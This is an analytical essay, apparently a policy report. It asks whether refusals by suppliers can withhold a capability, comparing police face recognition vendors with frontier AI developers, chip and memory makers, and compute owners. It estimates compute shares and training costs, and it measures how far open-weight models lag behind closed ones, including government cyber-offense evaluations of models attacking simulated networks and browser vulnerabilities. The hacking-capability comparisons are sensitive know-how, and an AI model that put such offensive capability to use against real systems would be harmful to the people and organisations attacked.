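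Microsoft may therefore have been withholding the best product on the market. But police with only NEC's five-year-old algorithm would still have seen the right person ranked first in about 96 of 100 searches, at least with good mugshots and a match in the collection. Checking the top 20 results would have raised that to about 97. The second-best supplier was an adequate substitute for ordinary mugshot searches, and the tenth-best probably was too. IBM and Amazon had never submitted an algorithm to NIST, so nobody could check how theirs compared.

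Not all of the 45 developers were serious alternatives. Grother and colleagues found error rates from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50 per cent, and concluded that the technology had not become a commodity. But good new developers kept appearing. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) records that the February 2020 update, four months before the pledges, added algorithms from 31 developers, eleven of them new to the search test.

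The supply of good algorithms has since grown. In the summer of 2023, seven of the top 22 vendors had submitted their algorithms within the previous three months, according to Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*. Keyless entered the NIST benchmark in February 2025 and came eleventh in one category six weeks later. In the same update, NEC came first in searches of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07 per cent (Biometric Update, *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reports that the gaps between vendors were narrowing by August 2026. A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the search rankings, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate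 facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

### Why it was easy to enter

The improvement between 2013 and 2018 came from convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognize visual patterns from many example images. Researchers published the main designs. *DeepFace*, a 2014 paper cited by Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition*, described one such system. The head of Ayonix complained in 2020 that most of the industry was training its products with the same freely available Google tools.

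He also complained that the resulting models needed a lot of computing power, though he was advertising a product of his own that needed less. Small organisations could evidently get enough, since Imperial College London was among the newcomers to NIST's search test in February 2020. A university department could not train a frontier AI model from scratch.

Photographs were harder to get. Grother and colleagues write that early researchers trained their networks on images of around ten thousand people, and that later ones used around ten million. A developer needs these pictures only for training. To identify a suspect, the software also needs a collection of named faces to search, and the police already had one. A Georgetown study found in 2016 that police face recognition databases covered nearly half of all American adults, partly because police could search driving-licence photographs.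 A new supplier would have found this collection the hardest input to assemble, but the police could change software and keep their pictures.

### Whether Clearview's database was a chokepoint

Clearview sold software together with a collection of three billion images it had copied from the internet. The images let police look for people who had never been arrested and did not appear in any official file they could search. No algorithm from NEC or Microsoft could do that without the pictures. If any single company could have deprived police of a capability in 2020 by refusing to sell, it was probably Clearview.

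Twitter, Google and Facebook, whose sites Clearview had taken pictures from, sent it cease-and-desist letters, but it went on selling. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE could already search the face images of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, which holds more than 1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). ICE seems to have wanted Clearview's pictures as well, which suggests that one collection does not fully replace the other.

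A smaller purchase offers similar evidence. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices some tribal lands, announced in 2026 that it intended to buy six Clearview accounts for missing-person cases without inviting other bids. But Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau had already been using Clearview for months, so its choice may reflect habit as well as any lack of rivals.

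Any lead Clearview had was hard to protect, because anyone could copy pictures from the open web. Grother's list of face search services in June 2026 includes PimEyes, Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai. Their collections may be smaller, and an American police force might not be willing or able to buy from them. A refusal by Clearview would probably have reduced searches of web pictures for a while without affecting searches of mugshots and licence photographs.

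### Police and immigration agencies since the pledges

In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium on selling face recognition to the police "until further notice", Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Microsoft was waiting for national rules, which the police reform bill before Congress in June 2020 did not supply because it never became law. IBM's withdrawal had no expiry date. So the pledges' weakness did not come from the companies quickly abandoning them.

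Meanwhile, federal use spread from the border to the streets. ICE agents now carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and returns possible names and dates of birth. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security, and runs on software from NEC. ICE has no contract with NEC but gets the results through Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which does. If NEC had refused to deal with ICE but kept CBP as a customer, ICE could still have had the app, unless NEC's contract stopped CBP from sharing it.

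Local police may soon not need their own supplier. CBP gave state and local forces a face recognition app in November 2025, and ICE plans to offer another to potentially more than a thousand local agencies, according to an internal document described in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). An officer would scan a face, and the app would check it against more than 250 million federal records and indicate whether to detain the person. Techdirt, a harsh critic of the plan, argues that the underlying technology cannot reliably verify identities and that the government deployed it anyway. If that is right, the government cares as little about quality as prison departments did, for the similar reason that other people suffer from the mistakes.

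Immigration agents' use of face recognition has clearly risen. The evidence is weaker for local police because, as a campaigner told Consumer Reports, most places do not require departments to disclose when they use the technology. The available figures also measure different things, such as departments with access, accounts and contracts. Local use has probably not fallen, given the new federal apps, but nobody can reliably estimate the percentage increase.

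### What the pledges may have achieved

Campaigners could reasonably claim the pledges as a victory. ACLU (2021) traces Amazon's moratorium to more than two years of pressure from civil rights groups, and Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, had come out against face recognition in 2019. A public retreat by famous companies might shame other suppliers or embarrass a city council into acting. It might also have kept a cheap, heavily marketed Amazon service from reaching small departments that had never considered face recognition, although Clearview's free trials gave small departments another easy way to try it.

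The other suppliers did not follow, and executives at several of them attributed the pledges to politics. Boston banned city use of face recognition within weeks of the pledges, but it was already considering the ban when they came, and San Francisco had passed its own ban before them. The protests are a more likely cause of both the pledges and the timing of Boston's vote. Bans also work differently from a supplier's refusal, because police cannot get around a ban by changing vendors.

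Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Congressional Democrats had already introduced the police reform bill that IBM's letter mentions, and later in June they proposed much stricter limits on face recognition. Neither proposal became law. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future had called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" in Fortune (2020) and predicted that the company's lobbyists would push for weak regulation. Her suspicion had some basis, since a Washington state senator who worked for Microsoft had written the state's face recognition law. But Amazon's extension of the pause counts against the idea that it only wanted a quick return to the market.

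Smith himself worried about responsible companies ceding the market to others, according to City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*. The record does not support that worry on accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, while NEC's software was among the most accurate that NIST tested. Even so, an NEC algorithm was one of two in the system behind what the ACLU described as the country's first known wrongful arrest involving face recognition, in Detroit. Smith had a better case on privacy, because Clearview had built its business on pictures people never agreed to give it.

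### Which firms to count

Judging the pledges by the fame of the companies would badly overestimate their effect, but counting every company with a product would overstate how many other suppliers police could use. Gartner listed more than 80 vendors worldwide in 2019, but some had poor software and others had no way of selling to an American police force. Several of the most accurate developers in NIST's tests are Chinese, and a US agency would be unlikely to buy from them.

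The useful number lies between these two. It includes the firms that already supply the buyer, and in 2020 reporters could name seven that supplied American police: Clearview, NEC, Idemia, Cognitec, Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta. That list was probably incomplete, since few of the companies that the news site Vice asked about police sales replied. The count should also include any firm that could deliver a good enough product before the delay mattered to the buyer, which adds many of NIST's newcomers.

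Counting suppliers also requires tracing the product through resellers and other agencies. If DataWorks Plus is selling NEC's algorithm, for example, a refusal by NEC could remove both suppliers. A list of ICE's own contracts would miss NEC's role in Mobile Fortify.

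## Counting the firms able to train a frontier model

New developers of face recognition software kept appearing partly because they could train a good program on modest hardware. But training a frontier model takes roughly 200,000 specialised chips running for three months. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, the combined capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Their share was 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

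Google had computing capacity equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

On these figures, AI resembles thiopental much more than it resembles face recognition. But most of the companies that own the chips don't train the best models, and the developers that train them use a much smaller share of the total.

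### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from the chip vendors' revenue. It divides that revenue by average prices to get the number of chips sold, then splits the chips among the buyers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, says its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks these estimates against what the customers spend on buildings and equipment. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 per cent, because Meta's total spending had grown too fast for the lower figure to be plausible. For Oracle it had little more than one research firm's estimate for 2024.

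To add up different chips, Epoch AI compares their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI. A recent Google chip therefore counts as 2.3 H100s, though it may not do 2.3 times as much useful work. The resulting shares could be off by several percentage points, and Epoch AI has also put the same five companies' share at about two thirds. The argument would be much the same with either figure.

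This figure for China's share is probably somewhat low because it omits smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. One very uncertain estimate is that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even twice that number would be only about one per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The capacity rented abroad could be the larger omission.

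### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers used for research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of 16 million operating |
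| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The shares depend on how long new chips take to start operating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter in its main scenario, which leaves about 16 million H100-equivalents operating out of the 20 million sold. If the delay is two quarters, 12 million were operating, OpenAI's share rises to about 15 per cent, and the five firms' combined share rises to 51 per cent. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, but they could have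 used slightly more than half.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that would power, given the mix Nvidia had been selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately calculates 1.64 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to judge how the parent company divides its chips between the AI lab and everything else.

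"Everything else" includes the large models Meta uses to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. By outside estimates, such systems used about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Google says about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other firms and runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The category also covers smaller developers that train language models, companies that run open-weight models for their customers, and work on image generation, biology or robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. Owners could move some of this capacity to frontier AI, and Meta seems to have done so in late 2025.

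### What one training run costs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The leading developers have mostly stopped publishing such numbers. A reasonable minimum for a frontier model in late 2026 seems to be 10^27 operations, twice Grok 4's total.

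Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so at 30 per cent utilisation it does about 2.1 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^27 operations then needs about 470 million chip-hours, which cost a little over $900 million at $2 an hour. Finishing in 90 days takes about 217,000 H100-equivalents. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it is now near 5 × 10^27 operations and costs more than $4.5 billion.

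OpenAI's budget suggests a figure nearer the lower end. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, about a tenth of which went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of this goes to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half goes to final runs, the year's final runs will cost $2.5 billion in total. A single frontier run therefore probably costs between $1 billion and $2.5 billion.

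Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. His chart counts hardware wear and electricity, a method that gives about half the cost estimated from rental prices. It can't include runs whose size only the developer knows.

### Why a sixth firm could train one model

The 217,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10^27 operations are only about 1.4 per cent of those operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Several sites not listed as used by any of the five could handle such a run. By Epoch AI's count, a data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia has had about 280,000 since January 2026, enough to finish the run in 70 days. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in China and the cloud company CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, each had about 130,000 by early March and would need five months. These times assume that a developer could use the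 whole site and link its chips into one system.

A sixth firm would still have to persuade an owner to rent to it. That became harder in 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent. Epoch AI suspects this was mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much computing power. But new supply is arriving fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire stock of computing power nine months earlier.

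Money is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for a firm that lenders trust. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing associated with the plan. A start-up without Anthropic's record would find it much harder to borrow on that scale, though a single training run costs a small fraction of $50 billion.

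### How many developers to count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the three American developers at the frontier in late 2026. Google DeepMind's place is the most debatable, since Epoch AI judged in May that it trailed the other two at agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. Meta and SpaceXAI have enough compute to reach the frontier but have not matched the leaders' models. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes these labs as apparently much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, but Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips to change that.

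Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading AI firms in China. Together they earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, and several release strong open-weight models some months after the American leaders reach the same level. Europe has no frontier developer. The closest is Mistral, in Paris, which has less compute than any of the five American firms.

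That makes three developers at the frontier and about fourteen at or within reach of it. As with face recognition, which number matters depends on how long the refusal has to last. If Anthropic withholds a model for three months, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind are likely to have an equally capable one. For a refusal lasting a year or more, most of the fourteen should count.

### Where one firm's refusal would leave no substitute

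OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. These cloud partners own nearly all the capacity the two companies use, so a developer that declines to train a model takes no chips off the market. Capacity can also change hands quickly. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that refused to train a model could expect its cloud provider to rent the chips to another customer, though SpaceXAI itself was not refusing to build anything.

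The supply chain above the developers has several more stages.

| Stage | Main firms | If one firm refused everybody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Its tenants would lose months, but could rent elsewhere |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China | Without Nvidia, a severe shortage until rivals expanded |
| Chip manufacture and packaging | TSMC | No substitute at scale |
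| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The other two could not make up the loss soon |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | No substitute, but existing machines would keep running |

A cloud owner can seriously harm one tenant. At the end of 2025, two Amazon sites filled with Amazon-designed chips probably supplied between 500,000 and 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented other chips from Amazon as well. Losing all of this capacity would have set Anthropic back badly but done little to OpenAI or Google, and Amazon could have rented the chips to someone else.

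Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so its refusal to sell would hurt nearly everybody at first. But other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, so its withdrawal would free factory time and memory for Google, Amazon and AMD, which already have competing designs. Chinese developers also have Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Developers seem slow to train on Huawei chips, though. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found only one notable lab, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), that had disclosed training on Huawei chips. Other labs may have used them without saying so.

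TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, is the first firm in the chain that nobody could replace. It controls about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. It also does the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory with shorter, denser connections than ordinary packaging can provide. All four big American chip designers depend on it. Google can stop buying from Nvidia and design its own chips, but it still needs TSMC to make them.

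High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, comes from three companies: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They have sold nearly everything they can make, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Their supply elasticity in the leakage formula is therefore close to zero in the short run. If Samsung refused to sell to AI companies, the other two could hardly add any output, so nearly all of Samsung's share would disappear from the total. While the shortage lasts, each company therefore has the power that normally belongs to a sole maker.

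Processor wafers were less of a constraint than packaging or memory. In 2025 the four designers took more than 90 per cent of the available advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of the advanced wafers. Phone and PC makers used many of the other wafers, and an AI company could outbid them.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC and the memory makers both need them. If ASML stopped selling, its customers would keep using their existing machines until those wore out or needed parts, so the shortage would develop over years.

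A refusal by TSMC would work faster, but it too would take months to have an effect. TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and installing the chip in a data centre can take weeks or months more. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but TSMC could stop the growth in computing power. That would soon matter, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

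So the most concentrated stage of the supply chain is several steps above the companies that talk about restraint, and the firms there have the same problem as Hospira, which could not keep thiopental from prisons without also keeping it from hospitals. TSMC can refuse a customer or a country, and governments have used export controls to make it do so. But it has no practical way to refuse a particular use, because it cannot tell which model a chip will train, and a chip that trains a dangerous model this month may rank advertisements next month.

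### Training first, matching later and serving many users

The first developer to reach a new capability has to pay for the experiments that fail along the way. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI probably spent about twice as much. Perhaps five developers worldwide can afford this, so one firm's refusal to go first could noticeably delay a capability, unless others are already close to it.

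This group may be shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two firms that together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples would hold about 80 per cent within five years. Limits on chip production or financing might well stop them before then.

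Matching a capability later costs much less. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax (roughly $32 million) and 12 per cent at Z.ai (roughly $27 million). A follower can skip some experiments because the leader has shown what works, and it can distil the leader's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If followers do save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their compute spending than at OpenAI, where the share was about 10 per cent. MiniMax's share is much larger but Z.ai's is only slightly larger, so the evidence for this explanation is thin. The budgets are still clearly low, and many more firms can afford them than the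 five that can afford to go first.

Large firms regain their advantage when serving a model to many users. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference for around a billion users. If the same split held at the end of the year, inference used about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly one million that all Chinese companies owned. A Chinese developer that matched OpenAI's best model could not have taken over OpenAI's customers using Chinese-owned chips unless other Chinese users of those chips gave them up.

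An open-weight developer doesn't need its own chips to reach those customers, because American cloud companies already run open-weight models for anyone who pays. But those companies were short of capacity in 2026. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a large developer shut down its service and its chips stood idle, many users would have to wait or pay more. If the chips' owner rented them to a rival, most users could move within weeks. A single laboratory or hacking group needs so few chips that neither outcome would delay it for long once an adequate model was available.

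## Measuring how soon cheaper models catch up

The best open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 usually matched the best closed models within three to seven months of the closed models' release, some with about a tenth of the training compute. Falling training costs alone cannot explain this speed, because a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute would need one to two years to catch up that way. Followers have other ways to close the gap, and a leading developer can obstruct only some of them, which affects how long a refusal to supply stays effective.

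### How a capability spreads

Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach a given quality with fewer operations, and chip makers keep selling more operations per dollar. Both trends make an existing capability cheaper for any firm, whether or not it has used the leader's product.

Followers also learn from what other developers publish, and even a release without technical details shows them that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not disclose its training method. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a similar model, R1, with a description of its training. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

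Distillation is a more direct way to catch up, but a follower can only learn from answers it can get from the leader's model. A leader can limit this by blocking certain requests or never selling the model.

Post-training lets a developer improve a model repeatedly without paying for a new base model. Once a firm publishes the weights of a strong base model, a university or a criminal group can improve that model in the same way.

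### What compute alone would predict

Suppose that a leading firm needs *C* operations to train a model with some capability, and that the requirement then falls *g*-fold a year. After *t* years, a new model with that capability takes *C/g^t* operations. A follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute can afford it when the two amounts are equal:

C / g^t = C / k, so t = ln k / ln g

With a tenth of the leader's compute (*k* = 10), the follower catches up in 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and in one year if *g* is 10. The formula holds the follower's compute constant. If it grows *h*-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln *g* + ln *h*. With *g* at 3, a follower that doubles its compute every year catches up in 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

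The best-known estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That makes *g* about 2.8. The paper's 95 per cent interval, a halving every 5 to 14 months, puts *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. A pair of models in Epoch AI's data suggests a faster rate. Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and took a tenth of the training compute. *g* is about 9 if we count from that version of GPT-4, or about 6 if we count from the original release in March 2023. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests 3 and 10 are reasonable lower and upper values.

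These figures cover only improvements in algorithms. If *k* compares budgets instead of operations, *g* should also include the falling price of computing. If a dollar bought 40 per cent more computing each year, a *g* of 3 would rise to 4.2 and the wait would fall from 2.1 years to 1.6.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more firms can reach any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each firm gets more out of the compute it already has, so the firms with the most compute can reach new capabilities first. After 2.1 years at a *g* of 3, the follower has reached the leader's old level, but the leader's compute has also become ten times as effective, so the leader is as far ahead as before.

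The main argument against relying on the leaders' restraint comes from the access effect. A growing number of other firms can soon build whatever the leaders withhold. The argument is sound for any fixed capability. But because of the performance effect, the leaders still decide first whether to withhold each new capability, and the open question is how many months that gives them.

The formula greatly overestimates the lag for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. That makes *k* about 11, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in less than six months. The formula predicts 13 months if *g* is 10 and more than two years if *g* is 3. Efficiency alone would explain the actual lag only if *g*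 were about 170.

The mismatch is larger when we compare research budgets. OpenAI spent roughly 40 to 60 times as much on research and training compute in 2025 as Z.ai or MiniMax spent in a year, and a *k* of 40 gives a lag of 1.6 to 3.4 years. So either the followers are getting a lot of help from the leaders' work or the benchmarks make them look closer than they are, and both seem to be true to some extent.

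### Measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about seven points on the index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average since January 2026 at four months, or eight points. Tech Jacks Solutions reports a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points for the later gap, so the apparent growth since October could easily be noise.

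Eight points is also the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A four-month lag looks short by comparison, but the lag in months and the gap in points need not agree. When a leader makes a big jump, the gap in points widens at once, even though the follower has only just fallen behind.

It is hard to measure how far an individual model lags behind the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But its uncertainty range also includes the score of GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, so on that result alone K2.6 could have been level with the leader or most of a year behind.

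*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in hacking skill, which matters more for many refusals. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

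On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warned that it could not tell from the figures whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

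The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, as AISI also found, and to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. That gives a lag of four months in hacking and six months overall. Another study, summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in a newsletter reposted by 4o4-ai, graded hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals and found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

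Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI had already placed its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at roughly the same level. GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so these methods must disagree by a month or two, and a judge should treat any single lag figure as uncertain by at least that much.

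The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, but neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Skill | Lag |
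| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available | General index | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
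| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The best available | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |

The followers are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's price overstates its advantage, because it didn't get as far as a closed model that came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier then. Short tasks that both models in a pair always solved give a fairer comparison. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

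Small models take longer to catch up than large ones, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. That is faster than the couple of years in Toner's account.

### Why the lag depends on the task

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored almost as high as the leading American models on general tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 scored 60 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and got a very different result.

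UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses, which gives an attacker control. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

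The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards turned off, so these models would have given an ordinary customer much less help. For someone who wanted to attack a company in July 2026, an American model's practical advantage over Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than its lead in the scores, and Kimi K3 may even have been more useful.

These results also differ from the lags above because they compare Kimi K3 with the best models of its own month. A wide gap can close quickly if the leaders have only just pulled ahead. This gap seems to have partly closed within about four months, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November.

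Long tasks widen the gap between models because small differences in reliability compound. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that succeeded at each step 93 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, and one that succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about two in three. Real attacks allow retries, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it is consistent with *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In Irregular's judgement, the remaining gap seems to lie less in basic knowledge than in sustaining a long operation through setbacks.

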